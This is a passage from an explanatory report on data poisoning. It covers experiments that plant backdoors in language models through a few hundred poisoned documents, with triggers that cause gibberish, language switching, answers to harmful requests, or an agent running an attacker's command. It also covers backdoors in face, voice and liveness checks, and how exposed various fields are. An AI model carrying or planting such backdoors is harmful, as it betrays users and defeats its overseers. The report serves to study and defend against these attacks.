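It may seem that a few hundred examples should disappear among millions. A simple version of the file filter shows why they need not. Suppose that the filter adds up evidence from many features of a file, and that one feature, $t$, is 1 if the file contains the odd string and 0 if it does not. The weight $w$ determines how strongly the string counts toward "safe". Training processes the files in batches of $b$, and after each batch it changes the weight by

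$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} (y_i - p_i)\,t_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is a fixed step size, $y_i$ is 1 if file $i$ is labeled "safe" and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the filter's current estimate of the probability that file $i$ is safe.

Clean files do not contain the string, so for them $t_i = 0$ and they contribute nothing to the change. Each poisoned file carries the label "safe" and pushes the weight up by $\eta(1 - p_i)/b$. After one pass through a training set with $n$ poisoned files, the total change is

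$$\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1 - p_j).$$

This expression does not include the number of clean files. If the company adds ten million more, the poison has the same effect, because the new files don't change what the filter learns about the string.

The same calculation shows why accuracy does not fall. The weight $w$ affects the result only when the string is present, so the filter treats every other file as before. In a real network, the same parameters serve many purposes, so storing the association can affect other behavior, but a large network has enough parameters to store a rare association with little effect on the rest. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports on 12 language models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, with 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Their scores on three standard tests differed from those of the original models by an average of one percentage point.

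Clean examples can also disturb the planted association, even if they never mention the trigger, because they update the same parameters. This could make poison less effective in a larger dataset. But larger models, which developers train on more data, usually learn more from each example. The simple calculation cannot show which effect is stronger.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues ran the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to that time. Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model, when it learns from a huge collection of general text. Earlier experiments had usually poisoned a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents.

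The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models also trained on more clean text. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every run three times with different random starting points, producing 72 models in total.

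Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded.

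With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, and the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it did not work. The share of poison in the largest model's training text was tiny:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. Although the share fell by a factor of more than 20, the result barely changed. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned examples.

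Souly and colleagues then trained an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The poison worked less well when many poisoned examples fell into the same batch. The team suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a behaviour, so ten examples in one batch would have less effect than ten spread across ten batches. Poisoned pages scattered at random through a huge collection will mostly fall into different batches, so an attacker does not need to arrange this.

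In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples required changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In these runs, a model of 8 billion parameters learned to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise.

The figure of 250 may not hold for commercial models. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. When the team trained the language-switching model further on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also did not give the pretrained models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Producing gibberish is also about the easiest thing for a model to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise objects that the result does not prove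 that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

### Later tests of the constant-number claim

In several later fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed varied. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000, for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed at least 23 examples for a reliable backdoor, while a model with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a model to take a hidden action alongside its normal work. In 161 runs, the attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data.

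The number of poisoned examples needed ranges from about 15 to 750 or more. For a given behaviour and model, this number seems to stay roughly constant as the amount of clean data grows, but it differs between attacks. Near the threshold, success also depends on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the same setup four times with different random starting points, and the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An outside attacker gets only one training run and does not learn the result until the model is released.

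Graf and colleagues' experiments on biased language models also suggest that the effect of poisoning depends more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the text, although the experiments set the poison as a share. A model with 65 million parameters, poisoned at 0.01%, was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and one with 709 million parameters, poisoned at 0.001%, on about 284,000. The poison raised the first model's preference for the favored company by 9.5 percentage points and the second's by 11.1, despite the tenfold difference in share. In three other pairs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens, the effects differ by one to five points. All these figures are for the models before any further training.

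The most serious challenge to the figure of 250 is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), by a group that included two of the people behind the original experiment. The group built assistants that run commands on a user's computer and tried to plant a harder behaviour, running an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then gave every model the usual later training on clean data. They counted an attack as a success if the assistant obeyed at least once in 32 attempts.

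With 250 documents, the attack never worked at any of the three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, it worked on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These three rates show no clear pattern, and each comes from a single run. The attack became strong only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. At that level, the attack on the largest model worked on 92.7% of prompts with the better of two triggers and on 10.5% with the other.

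The documents in this experiment were shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained much less poison than 250 did in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had been enough to produce gibberish, and the attack still almost never worked. Either the behaviour was harder to learn or the later training removed most of it. The experiment does not show which, because before that training a raw model has not learned the format in which an assistant receives its instructions.

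The difference matters to someone planting comments. At Graf and colleagues' rate, planting 250 documents would require attempts on about 190,000 pages. Planting 50,000 would require about 38 million attempts, and 500,000 would require about 385 million. A campaign of that size would be expensive and hard to hide.

Larger models were more vulnerable, however. At a 0.1% poisoning rate with the better trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text with the same number of poisoned documents, so size is the likely reason. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. If the trend continues, a much larger model might need far fewer than 500,000 poisoned documents, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

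### When the share still matters

Everything above concerns attacks that leave most inputs alone. Untargeted poisoning, which is meant to make a model worse in general, works differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the pretraining text of several language models with random material and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison and $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly follow

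$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and the length of its training.

Random text used as poison affects how the model predicts ordinary sentences, and clean text counteracts it by training those same predictions. A fixed number $n$ of poisoned documents in a collection of $N$ makes up a share of $n/N$, so adding clean data reduces the damage. If the damage were proportional to $(n/N)^{1.5}$, for example, ten times as much text would reduce it by about 97%. Clean text does not counteract a backdoor in this way, because it does not contain the trigger and so does not train the model to respond to it differently.

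Halder and colleagues measured values of $a$ that were not whole numbers, which is puzzling because $a$ should be 2. Successful training ends at a minimum of the loss. A small amount of poison should move the parameters a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ from that minimum, and the loss near a minimum increases with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues suggest that language contains many rare but informative examples, and that a model that learns from these also becomes more sensitive to poison. They prove this for a simplified model and offer it only as a hypothesis for real ones.

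An attacker who wants to ruin a language model must supply more poison as its training data grows, but one who wants a backdoor may not have to. Small, specialized models are more exposed to both attacks. If a company fine-tunes its filter on a few thousand files, someone who can supply a few dozen poisoned ones could compromise it.

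## Which fields have been named as most exposed, and on what grounds?

Papers on data poisoning often begin with a list of the fields it threatens. Since 2017 these lists have moved from particular security tools to whole industries. Most are based on how much harm an error could do, and few cite a measured attack in those fields.

### The published lists

Chen and colleagues listed exposed fields in 2017. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman did so in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), a paper on training networks to resist poisoning, as did Zhao and colleagues in their 2025 survey. Han, Atefi and colleagues give a short list in *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for finding poisoned images. Two other reviews from 2026 each cover a single field. *When AI Meets Wall Street* covers finance, and *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* covers devices that read brain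 signals.

| Source | Fields named | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Face recognition, fingerprint identification, spam filtering, malware detection, autonomous vehicles | Wide use, and what an attacker gains by getting past the model |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | Financial services, security cameras, autonomous cars, medical devices | Importance for security and safety, and poison that human checkers miss |
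| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Healthcare, finance, transportation | High stakes, and large datasets from untrusted sources |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Autonomous driving, health care diagnostics | Wide use, and growing reliance on outside data |
| *When AI Meets Wall Street*, 2026 | Credit scoring, transaction prediction, anti-money-laundering checks, algorithmic trading | Financial losses, with an experiment on trading |
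| *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, 2026 | Brain-computer interfaces | Experiments on recordings of brain signals |

Four of the five uses on the 2017 list are meant to keep someone or something out, so they have had adversaries from the start. None of the later lists includes spam filters or malware detectors. Medicine and finance, absent from the 2017 list, appear on most of the later ones, and self-driving vehicles appear on all four general lists. Six papers are too few to establish a trend, and nothing in the later papers suggests that filters have become harder to poison. The later authors seem to have considered where a mistake would do the most damage, whereas Chen and colleagues considered who wants to get past the model.

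The general papers usually list exposed fields in a sentence or two of introduction and do not test those claims. Yang and colleagues name medical devices and Han and colleagues name diagnostics, but both teams ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by seven properties, such as the attacker's goal and knowledge, but not by the field under attack. Chen and colleagues tested only one of the five items on their list, face recognition.

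The two specialised reviews cite experiments from their own fields. In the trading experiment, researchers measured how profitable each training example was, swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the least profitable ones, and retrained the model. Swapping 10% of the labels increased losses by more than 130%. In one of the brain-signal experiments, researchers passed a small share of the training recordings through a particular filter, which then worked as a trigger when applied to new signals. Both experiments began with the poison already in the training set, so they do not show how an outsider would relabel a tenth of a trading firm's records or add recordings to a device maker's collection.

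The number of published attacks in a field is also a poor guide to its exposure, because researchers choose fields where data are convenient. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) collected papers from leading venues on attacks of every kind, including evasion and model theft, for *FRAME*, a method for ranking the risks to a machine learning system. Computer vision accounted for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%.

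### What practitioners fear

People who build and protect these systems have also named poisoning as a major threat. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of which they classed as working in "security sensitive" fields, such as finance, cybersecurity, healthcare and government. They asked respondents which of 11 kinds of attack would affect their organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose theft of the model, four chose backdoored models, and two chose evasion. Poisoning and backdoors together make 14, but the two groups may have had different threats in mind, because a supplier can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data.

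Respondents could pick only one attack, so an organisation that feared theft almost as much as poisoning could not show it. The printed votes add up to 29, as does the table of organisation types (23 of them in the sensitive fields), but the table of organisation sizes adds up to 28, so it is unclear where the mistake lies. The sample included no startups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. Nobody chose attacks on physical objects. Kumar and colleagues think this may be because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones. A sample with a few carmakers might have produced a different ranking.

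Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst, whose main worries were phishing and ordinary malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic". Kumar and colleagues guess that respondents put poisoning first because of the notoriety of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users to post abuse.

The interview question also covered only damage, whereas Kumar and colleagues themselves write that risk depends on both the impact of an attack and its likelihood. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classes poisoning as a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk. If that is right, an organisation could reasonably call poisoning the worst attack it might suffer without ever expecting it to happen. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners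 on whether they had encountered such attacks.

A newer, much smaller study seems to offer only weak support for the fear. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in March 2023. Of the eight they asked about neural networks, five chose poisoning, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering. The question, as printed, was which of these "could be true about any Neural Network", so choosing poisoning means only that the respondent thought it was possible. The five out of eight can't be compared directly with the older study's ten out of 28, because the two groups answered different questions.

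Kakkad and colleagues also report that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. But the question they cite as their measure of concern, as printed in the questionnaire, is whether machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem. Someone could strongly agree with that without being worried about security.

The academic half of the study was 15 university students, who tried two security puzzles and answered questions about them as a teaching method. Nobody asked them to rank attacks, so the study cannot show whether academics and practitioners disagree about poisoning. The harder puzzle required the students to poison a bakery's chatbot until it mistook one kind of cookie for another product. None succeeded in the 15 minutes allowed, even though the chatbot learned from what they typed. This is weak evidence that poisoning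 is difficult, since only two of the 15 specialised in artificial intelligence.

### Four questions about exposure

Neither the lists nor the surveys show which fields an attacker could profitably poison. The sections that follow judge each field by four questions:

1. What is a corrupted decision worth to an attacker?
2. Do outsiders supply any of the training data?
3. How often do the owners retrain the model on new data?
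4. Who checks the labels and the model's outputs?

The flood forecast mentioned earlier matters a great deal, but an attacker would gain little from corrupting it. By contrast, an advertisement that gets through a spam filter does little harm but earns the spammer money.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports the best general evidence on access to training data, from a survey of 271 practitioners. About 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were public. But a company can restrict access to a dataset that contains material from the web. Among respondents whose data were closed to outsiders, 47% used nothing from public sources, while about 17% took more than half of their data from them. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned other people's models, which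 gives an attacker another opportunity.

Experiments often assume that attackers have more access than this. Grosse and colleagues compared practitioners' answers with 32 backdoor papers covered by an earlier survey. In 20 of these papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but most practitioners took either a large share of their data from public sources or none. Companies with more experience of AI tended to use less public data, so the largest and most valuable targets may be harder to reach. The respondents included people in healthcare, cybersecurity, the car industry and finance, but Grosse and colleagues did not compare access to data between these fields, so their figures don't show which is most open to outsiders.

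Frequent retraining gives an attacker more chances to add poison and a shorter wait before it takes effect. But updates on clean data can weaken a backdoor, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, so frequent retraining does not always mean high exposure.

Checking labels stops only some attacks. A reviewer will probably notice a known virus labeled "safe", but clean-label poison, which has altered content and a correct label, is designed to pass this kind of review. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the clean-label ones. Poison is even harder to spot in some kinds of data. According to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, researchers have poisoned brain recordings by changing only their frequencies, and the resulting waveforms look the same as clean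 ones.

Someone who reviews a model's decisions can stop a wrong one before it takes effect, without knowing whether poisoned data caused it. This helps only if the reviewer has an independent way to tell that the decision is wrong, and enough time to use it.

The four questions correspond to parts of the earlier condition for when poisoning is worthwhile for an attacker. The value of a decision determines the gain $G$, and data from outsiders makes access easier. Retraining affects the chance that the developers use the poisoned data and the time the attacker has to exploit it. Good checks reduce both.

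### Why high stakes are not enough

The stakes of an error can differ widely from a system's exposure to poisoning. Two imaginary systems illustrate this, the file filter from earlier sections and one that looks for cracks in photographs of aircraft engines.

| | File filter | Engine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Worst result of one error | An infected company network | A plane crash |
| Value to an attacker | Regular income for virus writers | Nothing, except to a saboteur |
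| Data from outsiders | Virus writers produce every harmful file | None, because the manufacturer photographs its own engines |
| Retraining | Every week | Every few years |
| Checks | Software assigns the labels, and nobody reviews most decisions | Engineers assign the labels, and a mechanic also examines each engine |

The filter is far more exposed to data poisoning than the engine inspection. A list ranked by the harm an error could do would instead put the engine inspection first, because an error there could kill hundreds of people.

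Shapira and colleagues express the same idea as a formula. Leaving out some rescaling, their risk score for an attack is

$$\text{risk} = f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_n \times r \times I,$$

where each $f$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the attacker can meet one requirement, such as altering the training data. The success rate $r$ comes from published experiments, and $I$ is the severity of the harm. Because the terms multiply, an attacker who cannot alter the training data gets a score of zero for poisoning, no matter how severe the harm would be.

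When Shapira and colleagues applied their method to six real systems, evasion by trial and error ranked among the top threats in nearly every one. In the case they describe in detail, a model that ranks customer reviews for an online shop, none of the five highest-scoring attacks was poisoning, even though the imagined attacker could submit reviews. In interviews by Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, poisoning got five times as many votes as evasion. One likely reason is that the interviewers asked only about harm, while Shapira's formula also counts how difficult an attack is. The systems also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Three experts gave the method an average of nine out of ten for accuracy, but they were judging rankings they had already seen, which is an easier test than comparing the method's rankings with their own.

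A score of zero is rarely realistic, because an attacker with enough money can usually get access to training data. An intelligence service that wanted the engine inspection to fail could try to recruit one of the engineers who label the photographs, and it would be willing to pay more if the stakes were higher. High stakes can therefore increase exposure, but only if someone wants the harm and can buy access to the data.

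## Why are face recognition and other identity checks exposed?

Identity checks exist to stop intruders, and in 2017 Chen and colleagues tested whether an intruder could use poisoned data to get past face recognition.

### Two kinds of key

Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They trained a network called DeepID to name the person in each picture, and without poison it was right 97.83% of the time. To imitate an attacker who knows neither the model nor its data, they made the poison from a separate part of the collection. This makes the attack look slightly stronger than it would be in practice, because the attacker's pictures resembled the training pictures more than a stranger's photographs would.

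The attacker wants the network to identify an intruder as a chosen person, the target. The simplest key is one photograph of the intruder. The attacker makes five copies, changes each pixel at random by up to 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and adds them to the training set under the target's name. In all ten trials, the trained network classified the original photograph and all 20 new noisy copies as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

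However, the network only had to recognise a photograph nearly identical to one it had seen before. The angle and light vary between pictures taken by a camera at a door, and random noise doesn't imitate those differences.

The other kind of key is a pattern, such as a cartoon or a pair of glasses, which can turn anyone's face into the target's. The attacker blends the pattern $k$ into a face $x$ with strength $\alpha$, a number from 0 to 1:

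$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x.$$

If a pixel has the value 100 in the face and 200 in the pattern, a strength of 0.2 gives 120, a change that is hard to see. For glasses, the attacker applies the formula only where the glasses would cover the face. The poisoned images show many different people, all labeled with the target's name, so the pattern is the only thing the images share.

The pattern's strength can be low in training, to hide it, and 1 (full strength) at the door, where the intruder wears the actual glasses. To see why this works, suppose that in a simplified network a pattern of strength $\alpha$ adds evidence $w\alpha$ for the target. Training at a strength of 0.2 raises $w$ until $0.2w$ outweighs the evidence from the face itself. At full strength the same pattern adds $w$, five times as much, and also hides part of the face. Real networks are more complicated, but the measurements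 are consistent with this explanation. With 115 training images that carried a random pattern at a strength of 0.2, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the attacker later used a strength of 0.1, 54% at 0.2 and 97% at 0.5.

| Key | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 5 | 100% |
| Cartoon, strength 0.02 in training and 0.2 in use | 115 | 83% |
| Random pattern, 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use | 115 | 97% |
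| Medium purple sunglasses, 0.2 in training and 1 in use | 57 | Over 90% |
| Large black-framed glasses, 0.2 in training and 1 in use | 57 | 7% |
| Any of the glasses, 0.2 in training and 1 in use | 577 | Over 90% |

Black frames took about ten times as many images as sunglasses, probably because they cover less of the face. The wrong pair of glasses never worked, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98% in all the tests with glasses.

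Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of the collection, but they are all labeled with one person's name. Each person has roughly 470 pictures on average, so these images would make up about a tenth of the target's pictures. Each would also show someone other than the target, so anyone who looked through the target's pictures would notice, however faint the glasses were.

### Real glasses and real cameras

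After these tests with digital glasses, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. They tested each friend on a network whose poisoned training samples included photographs of the other four, so it had not been trained on the face of the person being tested. The attack needed real photographs among the poisoned samples as well as digitally edited pictures.

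With sunglasses, two of the five friends passed as the target in every photograph once the training data included 40 poisoned images, 20 of them real. The other three still failed in some photographs with 200 poisoned images. Reading glasses worked less well, although each friend passed from at least one angle with 80 poisoned images. These figures are rough because there were five photographs per person for each pair of glasses, so a single photograph changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

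For a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects: sunglasses, stickers, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. They then fine-tuned three face recognition networks on these photographs, with a quarter of the training set poisoned. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time with every object except earrings, apart from white tape on one network (81%). With earrings, it succeeded between 58% and 85% of the time and badly reduced accuracy on ordinary faces.

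The earrings failed as a trigger because of their position. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off the face, it fell to 81%. Face recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, so an attacker has to put the trigger there.

These attacks were not always as hard to notice as those of 2017. Attacks using stickers reduced one network's accuracy on ordinary faces from 100% to 90%. If that network controlled a door, it would fail to recognise staff one time in ten, and they would soon complain. When the attacks used sunglasses, accuracy stayed at 99% or above.

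In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, an attacker needed roughly 75 to 140 poisoned photographs, about as many as Chen and colleagues needed. These made up 15 to 25% of the training data, far more than the 0.01% reported in 2017, because the clean training set had only about 430 photographs. In another test, the attacker wanted to pass as one of 65 celebrities who were also in the training set, but could add photographs only of the ten volunteers. Sunglasses still worked every time, stickers 85% of the time and tape 68%.

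By contrast, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that backdoors work far less well when the trigger's position or appearance differs from training, as it usually does in front of a camera. This is compatible with the findings of Wenger and colleagues, who photographed their objects in many settings and also flipped, rotated and shifted the pictures during training. An attacker who pastes an identical sticker into the same corner of every training picture should expect worse results. Later attacks use less conspicuous triggers, such as the subtle makeup described in *From Detection to Correction* (2025).

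### Stored faces that change after each login

In the experiments above, the network chooses from a fixed list of names, so adding a new employee means training it again. Many real systems avoid this by using the network only to compute each face's features. When a new user registers, the system stores the features of a few photographs as a template. At the door it computes the features $f(x)$ of the new picture and accepts the person if they are close enough to the stored features $y$, for example if

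$$\cos\big(f(x),\,y\big) > \delta,$$

where the cosine measures similarity and $\delta$ is a fixed threshold. The network itself never trains on the user's photographs.

A face's appearance changes with age, beards and lighting, so some systems add new pictures to the user's stored template after successful logins. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) gives Apple's Face ID and Touch ID as examples, and reports that Windows Hello required a PIN or password before an update. An attacker who gets hold of a phone can use these updates to poison the template, even without access to the neural network.

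The attacker wears printed glasses designed to move their features toward the owner's, just far enough for the phone to accept them. The phone then adds that picture to the template, which now extends slightly toward the attacker. The next pair of glasses can therefore be a weaker disguise, and eventually the attacker needs no glasses at all. If the phone compares new faces with the average $c$ of $m$ stored samples, accepting a picture with features $x$ moves the average to

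$$c' = c + \frac{x-c}{m+1}.$$

Adding one poisoned picture to ten stored samples moves their average one eleventh of the way toward that picture. A phone that compares new faces with the nearest stored sample instead of the average is much easier to poison, because one bad sample immediately makes it accept similar faces.

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims and counted it as a success if the phone then accepted at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. On one network, a single poisoned picture was enough for 40% of attackers under the nearest-sample rule but only 1% under the average rule. After ten attempts, the rates were 95% and 77%. These attackers knew the network, and success rates were mostly between 5% and 30% for those who had to design their glasses on a different network.

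The attack is less useful than it appears from these figures. The phone adds a picture to the template only if it has accepted the face, so an attacker who can poison the template can already unlock the phone by wearing the glasses. Poisoning makes that access permanent and removes the need for a disguise. But the attacker must get hold of the phone several times without the owner noticing. Lovisotto and colleagues pasted the glasses onto photographs digitally and did not test any of the products they name. They did not test fingerprints either, so the risk to fingerprint templates is an extrapolation.

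Poisoned pictures all shift the template in the same direction, toward the attacker, while genuine changes shift it in more varied directions. A check for this pattern caught over 99% of attacks within two poisoned pictures, but it also rejected 5 to 8% of the owner's genuine updates.

### Voices

A voice check over the telephone looks like an easier target, because nobody sees the caller and the attacker can play processed sound into the call. The most recent voice experiment, *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses as its trigger a filter that slightly delays frequencies around 4,000 hertz. The researchers filtered 5% of the training recordings, labeled them with the target's name, and trained three kinds of network to tell 251 speakers apart. On two collections of speech, filtered recordings of other people passed as the target between 94.7% and 99.7% of the time.

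The trigger is hard to hear, and a speech recognition program got 6.7% of words wrong in filtered speech, compared with 6.5% in the original. The trigger is also specific, and on one of the networks a filter centered on 3,500 hertz instead of 4,000 worked less than 1% of the time. In a simulated room with a strong echo, the attack still worked 82% of the time, but the network recognised ordinary speakers only 40% of the time, so nobody would use the network there. When Xiong and colleagues played the recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, the attack's success varied with the conditions and the network.

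A bank has to verify that a caller is the customer they claim to be, rather than choose among 251 known speakers. That customer's voice is usually not in the training data, so the attacker cannot label poisoned samples with the customer's identity. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) shows that ordinary backdoor attacks cannot be directly applied to this task. Its method sorts the training speakers into groups and gives each group its own trigger. These triggers can pass the check even if the attacker knows nothing about the customer. *MASTERKEY* (2023) instead uses a single trigger meant to match any customer. The paper reports attacks on 53 poisoned models, targeting 310 voices from outside the training data on each, and tests over the telephone network.

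The success of an attack on voice verification can depend on how the customer sounds, which the attacker cannot choose. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack triggered by clicking sounds. It succeeded up to 95% of the time when the network had to name one of its training speakers. For verification, the researchers targeted the training speaker who sounded most like the customer, and success reached 90% only when the two voices were very similar.

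### What if the photographs never leave the company?

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, call poisoning the training data of face recognition "frequently unrealistic" because access to it is often restricted. This is a good objection when an outsider would have to add pictures to a company's private staff photographs, but an attacker has other options.

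An insider could add the pictures, as Chen and colleagues assumed in 2017. This works if the company trains a network on its own staff. If it bought a system that only stores templates, an insider at the company has no training set to poison. The insider would have to work for the vendor, and would then face the same difficulty as with voices. The vendor's training data do not include the people the customer checks, so the backdoor would have to work for any face.

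An accomplice at the company could instead corrupt the registration step. In an attack developed by Chen, Shen and colleagues, the accomplice registers with a specially designed patch on their face, so that the stored template mostly describes the patch. Anyone who later wears the same patch passes as the accomplice. The researchers tested this on six networks, five commercial services and three devices, with success rates of up to 100%. The attack is not data poisoning in the usual sense, because it corrupts the stored templates and not the training data. It also takes much less effort, since it needs one registration instead of dozens of poisoned pictures and requires no retraining. Its drawback is that intruders get only the accomplice's access, and their entries are recorded under the accomplice's name.

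Finally, a company can keep its own photographs private and still start from a network someone else trained. Chen and colleagues tested whether a clean base network protects the company. They retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, a network trained on 2.6 million pictures, on poisoned data. The attack using five copies of one photograph still worked every time. The attack using faint sunglasses needed 1,154 poisoned images to succeed 95% of the time, about 20 times as many as before, but the one using real glasses worked roughly as well as it had on DeepID.

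A poisoned base network would be worse because, as Wenger and colleagues note, some backdoors survive fine-tuning on another company's data. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor that let one voice pass as any registered speaker. An outsider could poison a base network for face recognition by buying expired web addresses that public face datasets still list.

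Many systems first check that the camera sees a live person rather than a photograph or mask, and a company is likely to buy this part too. An attacker who defeats the check could hold up a picture of an employee. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) hid features of one fake face inside pictures of live faces, so the label "live" remained correct. The detector then accepted that fake every time in two settings and 43% of the time in a third. But they had to replace 50 to 80% of the live training pictures, which only someone in control of the dataset could do. Iwamatsu and colleagues say that the detector's overall accuracy hardly changed, but its average error rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1% in one of the two settings where it always accepted the fake.

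These recent attacks on voice and live-face tests targeted published research models. Of the experiments above, only those by Chen, Shen and colleagues tested commercial services, and they did not alter the training data. It is therefore uncertain how well poisoning would work on a current commercial system.

### How exposed identity checks are

A corrupted identity check is very valuable to an intruder, though how valuable depends on whom the intruder can impersonate. Passing as a cleaner may be enough to get through the front door, but a spy needs to pass as someone with access to the right laboratory. A backdoor in a vendor's neural network is worth more because it could give access to many buildings.

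Outsiders rarely supply photographs to an office door system. They can tamper with the public pictures and shared neural networks used to build it, but most could not tell which products their tampering would affect. A phone that updates its stored template of the owner's face learns from anyone who can briefly pass as the owner.

Systems that store templates are retrained infrequently, because new users can register without retraining. An attacker may have to wait for the vendor's next version. Templates that update themselves can change at every login, so an attacker who has the phone gets many chances in a short time.

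Checks are strongest in small collections, where someone who knows the staff would notice strangers' faces under a colleague's name. In a vendor's collection of millions of faces, the checking is left to software. One detection method that Wenger and colleagues tried found only about 40% of the poisoned photographs, and removing these reduced the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. A guard at the door can make people take off sunglasses, but no guard is present when identity is checked by telephone.

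Identity checks are therefore less exposed than the file filter, whose training data come largely from its adversaries. The most exposed identity checks are used where nobody watches the person being checked, and are either trained on public face images or voice recordings or built on a network of unknown origin.

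## Why are spam filters and malware detectors exposed?

Real malware detectors share the main weakness of the simplified file filter in the earlier examples: criminals write nearly all the harmful files in the training data. Spam filters have the same problem. Criminals also keep changing their methods, so the owners of these systems have to keep collecting new examples and retraining.

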